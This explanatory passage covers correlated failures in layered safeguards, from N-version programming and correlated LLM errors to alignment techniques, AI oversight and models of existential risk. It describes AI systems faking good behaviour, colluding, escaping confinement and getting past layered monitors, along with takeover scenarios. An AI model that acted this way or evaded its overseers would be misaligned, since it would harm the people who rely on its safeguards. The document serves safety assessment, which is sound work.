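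Engineers often estimate $\beta$ with a checklist covering factors such as separation, training and procedures. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, allows values from 0.1% to 30% and gives more weight to operating procedures than to physical separation. The scores rest on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that those in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary. The scores also describe industrial equipment, so an assessor can't simply reuse them for an AI system.

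The model is also limited by its assumption that a shared cause always defeats every layer. If some causes defeat only two of the three layers, the third is worth more than the table suggests.

An assessor can avoid $\beta$ by treating the layers as steps in a chain, like the one for theft by email, and estimating how often the second layer fails when the first has failed. If 10% of failures are shared, that happens 10.8% of the time, even though the second layer fails only 1% of the time overall. A fully independent layer that failed 10% of the time would be a slightly better backup.

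### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority answer. The calculated benefits of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

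Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Before the main test, each program had to pass 200 random tests. These differed for each program, because a shared set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

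Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

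Their data on pairs of programs show that a program can have an excellent record on its own and still be useless as a backup for another. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed less than once in 1,000 cases overall, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect an overlap of only about 0.3 cases.

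About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding, since the specification was clear. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

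The experiment involved one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

### The same mistakes from different AI models

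Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million cases. The others again failed together too often, on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common error was drawing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

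Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; the others averaged 173 failures each. Almost a third of the groups still failed, on average about 416 times each, and a group can fail only when at least two members are wrong on the same case. The beta-factor model would predict that voting removes the rare mistakes but not the common one, because the shared part of the risk in that model is the same whether one working layer is enough or two out of three have to agree.

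Many companies would use a second language model to check the first, and might buy it from a different supplier for safety, but there is reason to doubt how much this helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and raises the concern that models' mistakes will become more similar just as people come to rely on models to supervise other AI.

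Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. For human forecasters the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these studies measured safeguards. Two models that choose the same wrong answer on an exam may still detect different attacks, and Kim and colleagues' 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. The results are still evidence against treating a different supplier as proof that two models fail independently.

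A more direct measure of difference may be possible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected open-ended answers from 38 models. For each pair, they measured how much less space the two models' texts took when compressed together rather than separately, since texts with common patterns compress better. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their index of shared failure, which is zero at the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The link between difference and shared failure is modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers), but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A company could use such a measure to choose which models to test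 together, but it would still need to run the test, because on average even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would explain.

### Seven alignment techniques and what defeats them

Nobody can run a million test cases on techniques meant for AI systems that don't exist yet, so Dung and Mai relied on the literature and their own reasoning. They took seven techniques for giving an AI acceptable aims and seven conditions under which such a technique might fail, and judged each of the 49 combinations.

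Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train language models. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards those they prefer. In AI feedback, another model rates the answers by following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it.

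The other four differ more from current practice or intervene at a different point. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the network that correlate with concepts such as honesty, and alter them. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can solve, and the combined results train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

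| Condition | Techniques it may defeat, according to Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (unclear for Scientist AI) |
| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
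| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, spoils behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (unclear for Scientist AI) |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (unclear for debate) |

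The three techniques that are easiest to use share almost all their failure conditions. All five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two techniques, so adding those two gives a developer no protection against any of the five. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition the table lists for both. Scientist AI differs most from today's methods, but it would probably be less capable, so a company that fears falling behind has little reason to choose it.

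Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose weaknesses the others don't share to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They want more work on fitting debate into current training methods and suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and some of its details are open to dispute. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also omits how likely each condition is, so counting entries can mislead. If a dangerous generalisation that defeats all six techniques prone to it had a 5% chance of occurring, combining the six could never bring the risk below 5%, however few other weaknesses they shared.

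In practice, the most different techniques may be the hardest to combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering can all be applied to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its aims in the same process, and Scientist AI requires a new system design. Dung and Mai leave monitoring and tests for dangerous behaviour out of their analysis, but they think these are promising as further layers because they work so differently from training.

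### Many weak layers or one strong one

The Swiss cheese model was made for accidents, in which holes in different safeguards line up by chance, but an adversary looks for the place where they line up. People who write about AI safety therefore disagree about whether to build many imperfect layers or concentrate on one that is very hard to break.

Supporters of many layers reject the assumption that alignment must have a single complete solution. Like The Economist, they take bridge builders as a model, but they point to the use of spare supports as well as wide safety margins. For AI, they would combine methods that improve the system's aims with others that limit its abilities or confine it. These methods can strengthen one another, since an AI with limited abilities is also worse at escaping confinement. Supporters admit that a powerful AI might break every layer at once, but they expect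 that it wouldn't know exactly which safeguards it faces and would risk setting off an alarm if it tried to find out.

Their opponents reply that a capable adversary gets past every layer below a certain strength, so extra weak layers barely hinder it. However many ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs a company buys, they won't stop state hackers who know of a flaw that nobody else has found. The company would do better to spend the money on one layer that such hackers can't break. Each added layer also complicates the system, which creates new places for mistakes and makes a safety case harder to check.

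The two sides assume different patterns of failure. Suppose that each of ten layers stops 90% of attackers. If an attacker's chances at each layer are independent, one attacker in ten billion gets through all ten. But if attackers differ only in skill, and the best 10% can pass any of the layers, then 10% get through all ten. In that case, a single layer that only the best 1% can pass would let through a tenth as many attackers as the ten layers together. In Varian's terms, this is a "best shot" system, where security depends only on the strongest layer.

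Most real systems face a mixture. Suppose 1% of attackers are experts who can pass any cheap layer, and each cheap layer independently stops 90% of the rest. A strong layer stops 99% of all attackers, experts included, and fails independently of the others. With these invented figures:

| Safeguards | All attackers who get through | Experts who get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheap layers | 1.1% | 100% |
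| One strong layer | 1% | 1% |
| All four | 0.011% | 1% |

The weaker layers are well worth having against the general public. They won't stop an opponent who is certainly an expert, such as a hostile state or an AI far more capable than its overseers, so against that opponent the company is relying on the strong layer alone. An assessor should therefore decide which attacker to plan for and count only the layers that would hinder that attacker.

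This favours one strong layer where the worst attacker can do catastrophic harm, provided somebody knows how to build it. Nobody yet knows how to build one for advanced AI, and a layer that seems strong may have a flaw that its builders haven't noticed. A weak layer that stops no one can still be useful if it delays an attacker or raises an alarm. It seems risky to assume that an AI won't know its safeguards, since developers publish descriptions of them that later models may read in training. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that layered model safeguards that withstood ordinary attacks failed against one designed with layers in mind, and they recommend testing the layers as a system.

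### Checking a set of safeguards

Suppose the email company has three layers against hostile messages. A filter screens incoming mail, a second AI model reads the assistant's drafts before they go out, and the mail server refuses to send a customer's record to anyone else. An assessor can check them in four steps:

1. List everything that two or more layers have in common.
2. Imagine that each shared item fails, and see which layers are left.
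3. Test the layers together.
4. Choose the next layer for how it differs from the existing ones.

For the first step, Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause, which explains why one part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause could reach the others. Their coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For an AI system, the list might look like this:

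| What the layers share | How it could defeat them together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The filter and the draft reader run on the same model, so one wording fools both | Make one of them an ordinary software rule |
| Training data | Both learned from the same collection of past attacks and miss the same new one | Train one on different examples |
| Supplier | A faulty update disables both on the same night | Stop outgoing mail whenever a check doesn't respond |
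| Administrator | One stolen login can switch off all three layers | Require a second person to approve changes |
| Assumption | Every layer trusts messages from addresses on file | Have one layer work without that assumption |

Shared assumptions, in the last row, are the easiest to miss because they don't appear in any inventory of equipment. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at different universities and shared no code, but they still made the same mistakes in geometry. One way to find a shared assumption is to ask the builder of each layer what an attacker would have to do to get past it. If two builders give the same answer, their layers probably depend on the same assumption.

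Testing the layers together means recording what happens to each case at every layer. Suppose the company sends 30,000 harmless imitations of hostile emails, and the filter misses 300 of them. In a separate test, the draft reader misses 1% of bad drafts, so a manager who multiplies the two rates expects 1 attack in 10,000 to get past both. But the 300 emails that reach the assistant are probably the subtlest. Suppose each leads it to write a draft that the draft reader should stop. If the draft reader misses 30 of those drafts, the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

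If the draft reader had caught all 300, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such cases would be 1%, and the bound for the pair would be about 1 in 10,000. Much lower rates soon become impractical to confirm. A rate of one joint failure in ten billion, as in Dung and Mai's example of independent techniques, would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to take it for granted. An assessor who finds a very small joint probability in a safety case should check whether it came from multiplying separate failure rates, which assumes independence.

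Ordinary test cases also won't reveal what happens when a supplier's service stops or someone steals a login. The company has to cause those failures in a copy of the system, by switching off the shared service or logging in as the administrator and trying to disable each layer.

Suppose the filter and the draft reader each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures. Both then fail together in about 1 in 900 cases. Removing every failure of the draft reader except the shared ones, or buying a third AI checker with the same shared weakness, would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 1,000. Adding the mail server's rule, which works quite differently from both, would reduce it to about 1 in 18,500, even if the company is only 95% sure that the rule is free of mistakes. This assumes that any mistake in the rule is unrelated to the other two safeguards' failures. If the same stolen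 login can also switch off the rule, the company should deal with the login before relying on that figure.

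## Applying the models to society-wide catastrophe

The email company can send itself 30,000 imitation attacks and count how many get past each safeguard, but nobody can test a civilisation that way, and no AI catastrophe on that scale has happened yet. People who write about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or declines beyond recovery, still use both models. Some describe damage building up until society collapses. Others multiply together the chances of each of humanity's protections failing.

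### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips, which kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, none of which would be fatal alone. They weaken society until a trigger causes a permanent collapse.

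The accumulative path has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between economic, political and military systems.
3. They reinforce one another. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make things worse.
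5. A trigger that a healthy society would have survived brings about the collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they hear, which hinders every attempt to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

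The paper contains no equations, but a small calculation with invented numbers shows what the fourth step adds. Suppose society repairs a fraction $r$ of its existing damage each year, and new disruptions then add $d$ points. The total settles at

$$D = (1-r)D + d \quad \Rightarrow \quad D = \frac{d}{r}.$$

If AI adds 10 points of disruption a year and the repair rate is one half, the total stays at 20. If mistrust and overworked institutions lower the repair rate to one fifth, the total climbs towards 50, although AI causes no more disruption than before. Suppose society collapses at 60 points. The healthy society would survive a sudden shock of 30 points, which raises its total to 50, but the same shock would raise the weakened society's total to about 80 and cause collapse. At a repair rate of one tenth, the total climbs past 60 towards 100, so society collapses without any shock.

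Nobody knows the real threshold for society-wide catastrophe. Kasirzadeh lists what should go into setting one, including past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves its value to later work. OpenAI can test whether a model meets the company's definition of Critical, but there is no agreed unit yet for damage to society as a whole, so an assessor can't calculate a margin or an action level.

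She also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but societies recovered from its disruption, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

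For decisive risk, she recommends central control of the kind used for nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches and have researchers study how social harms compound as seriously as they study superintelligence. The proposal doesn't depend on knowing the threshold, since estimating it would require shared records.

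### Why "decisive" does not mean "categorical"

Kasirzadeh's terms describe the speed and form of a catastrophe. The gradual and categorical models describe how its causes combine, so either model can fit either kind of catastrophe:

| | Causes add up to a threshold | Every condition is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt catastrophe | AI systems slowly gain power, then destroy humanity all at once | A hostile AI strikes after every safeguard has failed |
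| Slow catastrophe | Dependence on AI grows each year until people can't reverse it | People lose influence for good because every way of regaining it has gone |

How to prevent an accumulative catastrophe depends on how the weakness and the trigger combine. In the calculation above they add up, so a shock of 40 points would bring down even the healthy society, and governments have to prevent the largest shocks as well as keep society resilient. If collapse instead requires both a weakened society and a trigger, no shock can bring down a healthy one, so keeping society resilient is enough.

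### Four ways to survive

The best-developed product model of AI catastrophe comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, who ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
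- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The stories are layers in a Swiss cheese model, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. If $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ stand for the success of each story and $\neg$ means "not", the probability of doom is

$$P(D) = P(\neg T) \times P(\neg C \mid \neg T) \times P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C) \times P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A).$$

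As in the chain for theft by email, each factor takes the earlier failures into account, so the stories need not be independent. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of opinions:

| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
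| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because a ninefold disagreement about each failure compounds four times. Even one hesitant person can end up with a wide range. Someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at 24%, which is an arithmetical slip.)

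Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, you must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau did. They think the difficulties facing each story make such confidence hard to justify. Their argument shifts the burden of proof to optimists, but it doesn't provide evidence for any of the percentages.

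Cappelen and colleagues' figures cover a few thousand years, and "doom" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. An assessor therefore can't compare them directly with a forecast of extinction by 2100. The probability that oversight fails, one of the factors they multiply, also rises over such a long period because the risk recurs. Safety methods may usually keep pace with AI, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous intervals whenever a new capability arrives before the protection against it. If oversight had an independent 1% chance of failing each decade, the probability of at least one failure in 3,000 years would be 95%.

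### When the stories depend on each other

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that people may enter the wrong numbers. The best way to oversee extremely powerful AI will probably use other AI, and that works only if the other AI is aligned. Someone with no idea whether oversight would work might give it a 50% chance, half of it from methods that rely on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, only the other half remains. The chance that oversight fails is then 75%, and the moderate optimist's risk becomes

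$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.375\%.$$

That is 50% higher than 6.25%, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly 33%. He adds that a ban on powerful AI is a crude form of oversight. If oversight is equally likely to rely on alignment, on a ban or on neither, only a third of its 50% chance of success remains once alignment and the ban have both failed, and the risk is 10.4%.

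His assumptions aren't quite consistent. If aligned AI always makes oversight work and misaligned AI never does, AI-based oversight must be as likely to work as alignment is to succeed, which is 50%, but his calculation gives it 25%. The general point still holds, though. The last factor should be the chance that oversight would work if alignment has already failed, which may be much lower than the chance most people have in mind.

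Trying to bring about one story can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they would have done. With invented numbers, suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance and nobody attempts a ban. The risk is then 25%. An attempted ban has a 30% chance of success, but if it fails, the chance that oversight works drops to 30%. The risk with the attempt is

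$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 24.5\%,$$

so nearly all the benefit has disappeared. Cappelen and colleagues describe an effect in the opposite direction. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that people should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban.

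Grossi takes these interactions as a sign that a linear model, in which danger passes through one layer after another, is too simple for a system where people react to the risk. The assessor can represent such reactions by calculating the product separately for each policy, but has to know about the reactions first.

The list of stories may also be incomplete. Dung, who co-wrote the comparison of seven alignment techniques, argued that the product gives only an upper bound on the risk, because aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones. In their published responses, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have left out much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party, where you can list the likely reasons for staying away and would be surprised by an unlisted one.

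The comparison is generous, since people have seen many friends miss parties. Grossi shows that giving an "other stories" entry a 50% chance of success lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the entry contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can give a sensible number for doom without assuming something about the unknown stories. The product of the four known factors is an upper bound only if those factors are right, and his argument about oversight suggests that people may set them too low.

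### Why accumulating risk needs other protections

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects that the four stories are designed for decisive risk. If scientific barriers stopped AI from becoming extremely powerful, society could still fill up with ordinary AI systems that make its institutions fragile. In that case, a technical plateau would not be enough for survival.

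Vredenburgh compares a society-wide catastrophe to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. Banks gradually held less cash in reserve, but for a long time a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore didn't lead to stricter rules, and the weakness became visible only near the tipping point. This undermines the plan of waiting for an accident to create support for a ban, because a risk that builds up gradually may not cause a suitable accident until it is too late. She recommends monitoring the resilience of the whole system and testing it under stress, as central banks have done since the crisis of 2008.

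Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include accumulating risk. If weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, they would say that no technical plateau had occurred, since the AI was evidently powerful enough. This preserves the formula, but anyone who adopts this wider definition of "powerful enough" has to give a technical plateau a lower probability, and that probability no longer depends only on how difficult the science is.

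Vredenburgh also sees a problem for the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. In an invented example, each of 1,000 AI deployments adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and the rule forbids any risk above 1 in 1,000. Each deployment falls well below the limit, but together they bring a risk of about 1 in 100. The principle doesn't settle whether to judge each deployment separately or all of them together.

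Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year of development makes further development more likely, so an ideal version of the rule would count that effect too. The yearly risk would also exceed the limit at some point, though they admit it may be hard to tell when. Another solution would be a shared budget for all deployments, like the one for privacy. Someone would have to set the budget and be able to refuse any deployment that would exceed it. Europe could not do this alone because the US and China would carry on, a point Cappelen and colleagues make about a ban.

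### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people's interests, and people have less power to make them do so. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

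Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm may have to replace its staff with cheaper AI to stay in business. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner wants. The four survival stories therefore don't easily cover this path, because Cappelen and colleagues define alignment and oversight in terms of AI systems that might have the goal of destroying humanity.

The argument is strongest on incentives and weakest on whether the loss would be permanent. People might still vote for higher taxes on AI companies or take back tasks they had delegated. The loss would be permanent only if every such remedy failed, so this slow catastrophe is partly categorical.

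Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give this path its own place in the calculation. They distinguish three final outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human influence. Let $E$ be the event that at least one of these happens, $\mathcal{C}$ a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, and $Q$ the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after such a disaster. The total risk is then

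$$P(E) = P(\mathcal{C})(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } \mathcal{C}).$$

The last term covers gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that leaving it out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance, humanity avoids a permanent outcome in nine disasters out of ten, and the path without a disaster has a 2% chance. The total risk is 3%. Preventing half of all disasters would lower it only to 2.5%, though someone who had omitted the last term would believe that the risk had halved. (They give no numerical estimates, so these figures are invented.)

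They also object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one general risk score. A system with no autonomy would score zero, even though a person could still misuse it. A system without direct access to tools can also do harm if people act on what it writes. Letting a single zero decide the score therefore needs a justification for each route to harm.

Separating disaster from recovery helps expose gaps in an argument. Kasirzadeh's scenario describes in detail how a disaster might spread, but includes much less about why survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki require evidence for each step, and a claim of extinction needs the most, because people live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure.

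### What could count as evidence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)* describes the difficulty at this scale as deep uncertainty, where people disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. An engineer who doubts the Palmgren-Miner rule can test it by breaking more metal parts. An assessor can't test a model of society-wide catastrophe that way, and has to look for evidence about parts of the model instead.

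The product model needs evidence about how each protection performs after the earlier ones have failed. For oversight, researchers can train a model to misbehave and check whether monitors catch it. A high detection rate would be evidence that oversight works on similar models, but not on much stronger ones. For bans, researchers can look at historical precedents. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good case in which unrest over jobs led to a lasting ban on automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. This is a reason to assign a low probability to a ban prompted by job losses, but a ban prompted by a deadly accident might be more likely.

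Recovery times would be the most useful evidence for testing the gradual model. If hospitals, markets and power grids take longer to recover from similar disruptions as they come to rely on AI, the repair rate is falling, as the model predicts. If recovery times stay the same or get shorter as AI spreads, that counts against the model. Stress tests could measure recovery without waiting for a crisis, for example by making a hospital work for a day without its AI systems. Financial crises show that hidden fragility can build up in a connected system, but economies have recovered from them, so they can't show that a collapse would be permanent.

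Agreement between estimates is much weaker evidence, especially if they come from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10% (2026)* reports that the models' estimates averaged 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts showed no such agreement. Newer models agreed more closely, but this may be because they learned from the same texts. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of answers, so asking models is also a poor way to find neglected routes to catastrophe.

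A single percentage doesn't show how little evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using "belief" and "plausibility" instead. In the standard version of this method, belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the weight of evidence against it. Suppose an assessor judges that 5% of the evidence points towards a permanent collapse, 55% points against it and 40% is inconclusive. Belief is then 5% and plausibility is 45%. If the assessor had to give one probability, they might say 10%, but someone with far better evidence might say the same. The weights are still judgements, but the 40-point gap between belief and plausibility shows how much is still unknown.
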